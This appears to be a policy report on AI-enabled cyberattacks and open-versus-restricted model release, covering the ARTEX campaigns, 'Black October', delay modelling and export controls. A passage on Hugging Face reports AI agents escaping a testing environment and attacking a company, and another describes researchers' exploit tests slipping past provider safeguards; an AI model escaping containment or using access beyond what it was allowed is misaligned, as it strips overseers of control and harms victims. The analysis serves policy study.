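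Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that the alleged leader of a hacking ring began using AI heavily in August and that this greatly expanded the operation. He had no computing degree and learned from blogs and videos, but he had also carried out mock attacks while working at a security company. AI helped with the break-ins, but the ring recruited people online to phone employees and pressure them so that victims would pay.

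iAfrica reports that the ring mostly used ARTEX. This can be true only of its last few months, because ARTEX did not exist for most of the period and police had already arrested six of the seven by the end of September.

The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. Rohit Nambiar, who co-wrote Google's report on ARTEX, partly agrees. He described the activity his team had seen as the work of "skids", slang for low-skilled hackers who use other people's programs, though he said there was no evidence of attacks without a human in charge. But the best-documented attackers had some experience. The Seoul leader had been paid to test networks, and the state groups had years of practice. Nobody has yet published a detailed case of a complete beginner using AI to break into a well-defended organisation.

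### Black October

So many serious security problems became public in the third week of October 2026 that people in the field started calling the month "Black October". Some were attacks, and others were flaws that researchers had found, often with AI, and wanted fixed. The table sorts the main events described by Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, and in a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

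| Event | Attack or discovery | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak keys for eMudhra certificates, which vouch for websites | Discovery | Unclear |
| Two critical flaws in the programming language PHP | Discovery, then attempted attacks | Helped researchers find the flaws |
| A flaw of the highest severity in GitLab, a platform for storing code | Discovery | Unclear |
| More than 1,400 fixes in one Microsoft update | Discovery | Claude apparently found many of the flaws |
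| A compromised version of LiteLLM, software for connecting to AI models | Attack | Unclear |
| One criminal's intrusions at more than 100 companies | Attack | AI agents carried them out |
| ARTEX attacks on hundreds of organisations | Attack | AI agents carried them out |
| Disruption of refrigeration in French supermarkets | Attack | Suspected but unconfirmed |

About half of these events were discoveries, which account for nearly all of the flaws and for the most alarming headlines. An example is an attack on PHP, some version of which runs on around 70 per cent of websites. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that this kind of attack was possible, but nobody had made one work until two teams did so with AI. They were the security firm Calif, which used OpenAI's models, and Google's subsidiary Wiz.

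Someone then leaked the details before a fix was ready. OpenAI announced the discovery to a much wider audience the same day, while volunteers were still doing much of the repair work. The fix came out on 21 October but did not at first cover older versions. The US National Security Agency told website owners to install it at once or go offline, and some governments temporarily took sites down.

Cloudflare's chief executive said the company, which carries a large share of web traffic, saw attempted attacks on the PHP flaws rise from thousands to millions. But attempts can fail, and one person with a script can make many of them. On 23 October CrowdStrike judged that the difficulty of turning the flaws into a working attack would probably limit widespread attacks in the short term.

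The discoveries forced defenders to repair a lot of software in a hurry, but once researchers report a flaw, criminals can no longer keep it secret. Google's researchers estimate that AI has doubled the monthly number of publicly disclosed flaws in 2026. That number would rise whether AI was mainly helping attackers or defenders, so we can't use it to tell who is winning.

The number of attacks also seems to have risen. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Some of the increase may have come from analysts learning what to look for, since CrowdStrike had just published its first report on ARTEX.

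### Could the world have survived an open Mythos?

A few weeks before Black October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that people had exaggerated the danger of open models. GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have followed existing trends at a faster pace.

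He returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He still largely stood by it, but he was nervous, and he stressed that he was no expert on cyber security. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period in which the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works. But he noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For instance, the Firefox exploit that Ament and colleagues built with GLM-5.3 works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared.

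Lambert was responding to strong warnings. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert found the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's warning of chaos more reasonable.

The main weakness in Lambert's argument is that GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview, which gave Anthropic's selected partners time to look for flaws first. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before the partners had done any of that work, so the world's survival in September does not show that an earlier open release would have been safe.

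A month is also a short time to judge by, since extortion crews took about a month to start using ARTEX and the bank attacks came a month after that. The ARTEX attacks are not strong evidence against Lambert either, because the FBI found that most attackers ran it on DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. The attacks show more about what a fast scaffold can do with an inexpensive model than about what attackers could do with a model like Mythos.

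So far, events fit Mowshowitz's warning better than Wiblin's. Companies and governments have had a very bad autumn, but essential services have mostly kept running. Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, wrote during Black October that things would get worse before they got better and that defenders needed to hold on for about 18 months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer believed the industry could simply patch every flaw. Sundararajan points out that both companies may profit from selling protection, though their forecasts could still be right.

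### Defenders without access

People who need to defend themselves can be outsiders too. Hugging Face had to analyse the July 2026 attack with an open model because the closed ones blocked all of its requests, its engineer Lewis Tunstall says in Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*.

The intruders were AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that they were its own and had escaped from the protected environment where it was testing them. The victim could not get help from the closed models it tried.

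Tunstall's second reason for using open models in an emergency is that the victim can run them on its own machines, so its private data never goes to an outside company. Swiss banks are interested in open models for the same reason.

Andrei Kucharavy, the security lead for Switzerland's open model Apertus, thinks open models can narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, and notes that the recent incidents involved closed laboratories. Maxime Stauffer, who directs a policy institute in Geneva, agrees that open models are mostly beneficial for now. He worries that this will change as they become more capable, since nobody can recall them once they are released.

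The Hugging Face case is weak evidence that defenders need open weights, since a closed model would have worked if its developer had already approved the company. But a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains PHP is much less likely than Hugging Face to have a developer's approval.

### A biology experiment with 153 novices

AI seems to have helped outsiders much less in biology, where the best evidence comes from an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together simulated part of the work of producing a virus.

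In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group. That is about four people against five, too small a difference to mean anything. With so few successes in either group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling.

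The trial used models from the middle of 2025, before the large improvements of 2026, so its result is a year out of date. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with newer models. Swissinfo also mentions that Anthropic blocked recent attempts to use AI for biological weapons.

There is still good reason to expect biology to lag behind cyber. A computer runs whatever code a model writes, and if the code fails, the model can read the error and try again within seconds. A novice in a laboratory has to handle living material, wait days for a result and then work out which of many small mistakes ruined it. Much of this requires tacit knowledge, and a lack of it held back even Aum Shinrikyo's trained scientists. Biological work also needs materials and equipment, which a model cannot supply.

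The biology trial had a control group, but its participants were volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone. Nobody knows what the people behind the real cyberattacks would have done without AI. The Seoul ring offers the closest comparison, because it had been breaking into organisations for months before its leader began to rely on AI. It then carried out more attacks, although it was also gaining experience.

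### Predictions about a first AI-enabled terrorist attack

Most of the known attackers have been spies or thieves. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how terrorists might use AI in a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might help them. It ends with two invented scenarios and nine predictions, which it describes as falsifiable, about how the first major attack may happen.

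The ARTEX campaigns do not test these predictions directly, because espionage and extortion are not terrorism. The absence of an attack so far does not test them either, because they are about how the first attack will happen. An attack would test them only if investigators could establish which model the terrorists used, how they got it, whose decisions had left it available to them, and what they could already do without it. In the Korean bank case, it was still unclear afterwards who the attacker was and how much Claude had helped, even though the attacker had left AI sessions and configuration files on open servers.

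## Can those who hold a capability deny it, delay it or prepare for its spread?

Developers and governments can try to keep a dangerous AI capability from outsiders permanently, delay their access so that defenders can use it first, or assume that it will spread and make society harder to hurt. Most policies mix these strategies. Advocates of the different strategies disagree mainly about how long anyone can contain a capability.

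### Denial

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, make the best-known case for denial. They expect the great powers to compete over AI and to deter each other's most dangerous projects by threatening sabotage. But they argue that every government has an interest in keeping powerful AI from terrorists and small pariah states. Their plan borrows from how governments control weapons of mass destruction.

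- Compute security: governments would keep track of the most advanced AI chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and having the chips report their location.
- Information security: developers would protect the weights of their best models from thieves, including their own employees.
- AI security: developers would detect and block malicious use, much as companies that make DNA to order can refuse orders for known pathogens.

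The plan treats chips as the uranium of AI. The comparison works fairly well for training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips that few companies can make. It works less well once a model is trained, since a copy needs no new training. Protecting weights from theft also doesn't stop a company from publishing them.

Hendrycks and his co-authors admit that the technology is the easy part. Engineers can probably add location reporting to a chip, but it is much harder to enforce export rules across many countries, confirm that owners have scrapped their old chips, or stop an employee from leaking model weights out of principle.

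### Delay

If defenders get a capability first, their head start will probably last only months. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, the company expected many others to build comparable models within six to twelve months. On one test of building exploits, an open model came close to matching Anthropic's model after four months.

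*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a more flexible restriction. Developers would test each model's risks to decide how openly to release it, and would publish the weights only with credible evidence that people can manage those risks. This would leave weaker models open while holding back the most dangerous ones. But as they point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

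### Preparation

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, treats the spread of a capability as certain. She calls the time between the first developers reaching it and its becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use that time to strengthen its defenses. Against cyberattacks, this would mean finding flaws and updating machines faster. New capabilities are expensive at first and cheaper later, so the buffer exists even if no one withholds a model.

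A buffer is useful only if people know it has begun. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn of "adaptation lag", in which safety measures fall behind fast-changing capabilities. They argue that society's ability to protect itself depends on the time between a developer telling the government about a capability and malicious people getting it. When they wrote, government institutes tested models only before outside release, so a company could have used a dangerous model internally for months without the institutes knowing.

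They also say that most safety practices take developers more than two years to prepare. Hospitals and water companies are unlikely to be much quicker. If open models trail the leading ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, anyone who hasn't begun preparing when the first dangerous model appears will have too little time before an open model matches it.

### A model of who gets delayed

All three strategies need time, but a restriction does not give everyone the same amount. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out whom restrictions slow down, comparing four policies: keeping an AI model under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders and publishing it later, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost none.

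Commey's model divides the people affected into three groups. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, will look for another way to get the capability if they are denied access to the restricted AI model. They might steal it, train another model on its answers or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders range from large companies to a volunteer who maintains one program.

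The main assumption is that skilled attackers and defenders without a substitute have a constant chance of finding one, however long they have been looking. Each group finds substitutes at a rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey also assumes that the groups search independently, that a substitute is either good enough or useless, and that the developer publishes when it said it would.

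Restriction slows defenders more than skilled attackers whenever the attackers' λ is higher. A higher λ for attackers is plausible, because a criminal can use a stolen account and a hospital usually won't. Skilled attackers will then, on average, have the capability for more of the restriction period than defenders do.

Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute for a withheld capability are 0.95 a year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. The share of a group still without a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the group's rate. Suppose there are 100 skilled attackers, 100 defenders and 100 opportunists, and the opportunists cannot get a substitute. After one year, about 39 skilled attackers, 50 defenders and all 100 opportunists would still be without one.

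| Group | Have a substitute after a year of restriction | Would gain the capability if the developer had published |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 61 | 39 |
| Defenders | 50 | 50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0 | 100 |

Advocates of open release could cite the first two rows, where publication helps more defenders than skilled attackers, and advocates of restriction could cite the third. The right policy therefore depends on how much harm an opportunist does with the model and how much protection a defender gets from it. It also depends on the rates, which Commey chose as examples and did not estimate from data. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, publication helps the attackers more.

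### When a window gives a real head start

Selected defenders get a head start only if they have protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability is

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the skilled attackers' rate. Commey sets μ at 2.5, an average of just under five months. With λ at 0.95, a window of four months gives defenders about a 50 per cent chance of a head start, and a year gives them 70 per cent. No window, however long, can raise it above 72 per cent, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, even a one-year window succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. A developer that announces a long window has therefore promised very little unless its partners can act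 quickly.

Commey recommends tying publication to milestones, such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not manage alone. The developer can't tell from a date alone whether anyone is safer.

Permanent restriction is the best policy in his model when opportunists would do severe harm and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes. It also does better when being unable to recall published weights would be very harmful. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 44 per cent, a defender-first window in 31 per cent, permanent restriction in 18 per cent and publishing with almost no safeguards in 7 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations he tested, not probabilities that each policy is best. Permanent restriction was best in 32 per cent of combinations when he allowed a wider range of assumptions, and in 8 per cent when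 he used a narrower one.

The hardest assumption to accept is that attackers and defenders search independently. When Zhipu published GLM-5.3, people on both sides could download it the same day. Commey acknowledges that his model rules out shared events like this, but open release has been the most important way for outsiders to get AI capabilities. After such a release, the two groups differ mainly in how fast they can put the model to use. In a separate test of this difference, he finds that publishing immediately with safeguards beats giving defenders access first only if defenders are faster than attackers.

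### What firms did with Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing provides the first good evidence of how selected defenders use their time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied 13 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, including Microsoft, Google, IBM and Anthropic. It counted the software flaws they disclosed in the six months before and after the launch and compared the change with that at 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic had barred from its models.

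Disclosures by the organisations with early access rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws a month for an average organisation that had previously disclosed 29 a month. Relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms without early access, they rose by only about 40 per cent, and the statistical evidence was weaker.

The two figures conflict less than they seem to. The comparison with the 26 firms stops in May because Anthropic expanded the programme in June and may have admitted some of them. The increase relative to the Chinese firms was also smaller at first, roughly 27 per cent in the first month of access and 68 per cent in the second. The 26 firms could also use public American models, so the lower figure, though it covers only two months, may be closer to what restricted access added.

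Many of the extra flaws were serious. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. The number that an average organisation's own staff found went from about 4 a month to 32, which suggests the model was finding new flaws and firms were not just clearing a backlog.

It is less clear that anyone became safer. Each month, these organisations' newly disclosed flaws included about 6.5 that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The share exploited fell because disclosures rose, but Mosk calls this evidence only suggestive. A firm that scans its own code will mostly find flaws nobody is attacking, so the share would fall even if attackers were just as busy. His counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change either way. Any protective effect may take longer to show, because attackers that summer were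 probably using mostly exploits they had developed before the launch.

Some of the benefit may have spread beyond the selected firms. Independent researchers who had worked only on those firms' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese companies. They apparently moved to code where they didn't have to compete with Mythos, although some of the decline may have begun before the launch.

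Anthropic gave Chinese manufacturers no such access to the model, although they are among those best placed to fix weaknesses in their own products. These weaknesses can hurt people in other countries, because attackers often take over Chinese home routers and cameras and use them in large networks.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Large companies seem to have kept up with the extra flaws. Mosk finds no sign that vendors with access took longer to fix flaws that outsiders reported, though he could measure this only for flaws the vendors had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic says public disclosures lag behind discoveries because firms give users time to update before revealing the details. The unseen backlog could therefore be large.

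Volunteers who maintain open-source software are struggling to keep up with the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, Techzine reports, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* puts the total in June at 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all kinds. That is 6 per cent, a poor start even given how little time maintainers had had to respond. In Commey's terms, the rate at which defenders deploy protection may be high at Microsoft but very low among volunteers.

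In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to check AI-discovered flaws, rank them and pass them to the people who can act on them. Toner's argument implies a need for this kind of preparation. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on whether fixes were arriving any faster.

### Fixes that reveal the flaw

A published fix can help attackers as well as defenders. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that much real-world harm comes from flaws that software makers have disclosed but many users have not yet patched. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's researchers found in June that Mythos Preview could turn recent fixes for Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each.

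By October an open model, GLM-5.3, could do some of the same work. Ament and colleagues tested it on Firefox, acting as attackers with little skill and giving it only information that was public when Mozilla released each version. It always succeeded within 48 hours, and in one case it took 12 hours. Each success cost $1,000, not counting the more than $100,000 the team spent on building a test environment and on earlier attempts. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that too.

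Similar attempts on Google's Chrome also cost around $100,000 but failed. The Firefox result may be hard to repeat because, against the most recent versions, the model relied partly on a separate, unpublished flaw that Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it.

The test still exposes a problem for every strategy that relies on patching. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, but the model needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to deliver fixes faster and to keep them private until delivery. Companies with closed code can do this more easily than open-source projects, which usually work in public.

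### China's draft export ban

China, whose companies publish many of the leading open models, is moving to restrict them. In July 2026 a statement from its World AI Conference endorsed international open-source ecosystems, but in October its Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that language models the government considers "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. In November they still described the plan as a draft.

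Companies have already changed what they release. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest main Qwen model. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of Hy4 before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 before the government made its proposal, after warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

The effect of these reductions is hard to judge. In late October, Ament and colleagues thought, based on Moonshot's early test results, that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of training is cheap and useful but can't remove all the risk. Leaving it out may also make a model worse at defence, because building an exploit is one way to confirm that a flaw is real. None of this affects the copies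 of GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek's models that people already have.

China's motives are probably mixed. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, thinks the government increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets. A government that wants to keep a weapon for itself can help deny it to outsiders, but may change its mind when an ally wants a copy.

### The American argument over exports

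The United States first tried to control access to hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). SC Media reports that the government has since lifted the order.

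Open weights are harder to control, but Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce their risks if applied at the right points. A government could restrict publication of the weights or access to the chips that developers need for training. But an American rule about publication would not bind Chinese developers such as Zhipu or DeepSeek, much as the old encryption rules did not bind European software companies.

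American policy on chips and open models also limits the spread of AI in some ways and aids it in others. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models and called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. Commey reports that in January 2026 the government relaxed its rules on selling China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, deciding case by case instead of presuming refusal. He points out that chip controls may slow the training of new Chinese models but can't stop a company from publishing one it has already trained.

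### AI beside earlier weapons

The table compares AI with four earlier technologies on the conditions that seem to have mattered most for denial. The last row mainly describes cyber capabilities.

| Technology | Suppliers | Scarce inputs | How easy it is to detect | Shared interest among holders | Available defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | Many rival makers and governments | Powder, and later factory-made cartridges | Moderate for shipments, low for single guns | Low, except in peacetime Japan | Partial, from walls and other guns |
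| Nuclear weapons | A few states | Enriched uranium or plutonium | High for production plants | High against arming terrorists | Very little, apart from the threat of retaliation |
| Encryption | Anyone who can program | Almost none | Very low | Low, since allies competed for customers | Police can get into the phone or computer itself |
| Small drones | Mostly Chinese companies | Parts, mostly from China | Low, because they look like civilian goods | Low, though China acted to protect its own interests | Jammers, but not against fibre-optic control |
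| AI | A few frontier developers and several publishers of open models | Advanced chips, mainly for training | High for large data centres, very low for copied weights | Partial and perhaps growing | Patches and monitoring, if people use them |

Denial has the best chance of working before a developer trains a model, while the capability still depends on rare chips and a few companies. At that stage AI resembles nuclear weapons. Once a developer publishes the model, AI is more like encryption, though hardware still matters a little. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. A lone hacker probably doesn't own that many but may be able to rent them.

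Of the factors in the table, shared interest is the easiest for governments to change. One French-held port was enough to undermine the Brussels Act, and one company that publishes its model weights could undermine an agreement on AI. China's draft ban makes such an agreement a little more likely, although China and the United States each seem more worried about the other than about outsiders.

Commey notes that in Ukraine, as in Myanmar, cheap drones first helped the weaker side but lost much of their advantage once both sides had them. He compares drones with AI only in how access to them spreads.

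### Where the comparison breaks down

Because AI is general-purpose, a government that restricts chips or models also restricts medical research, programming and cyber defence, whereas refusing uranium to a terrorist group sacrifices almost nothing. It is also hard to judge users' intentions from their requests. Ament and colleagues described their Firefox test as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them, although they say their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's.

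A developer can also withdraw access to a model that it hosts, as Anthropic did when it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. No gunmaker or patron in the earlier cases had that kind of control. The CIA, for example, spent years trying to buy back its Stinger missiles. But the shutdown also took the models away from everyone who used them for legitimate work, and withdrawing access doesn't work once a model's weights are public.

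Finally, people can repair the target, as those who installed the patch for EternalBlue did. Defenders with a good AI model can therefore remove some of the danger permanently, which was rarely possible with guns or drones. This advantage is mostly limited to software. If AI eventually helps an outsider make a pathogen, defenders won't be able to make people immune quickly, because even a vaccine would take months to develop and deliver.
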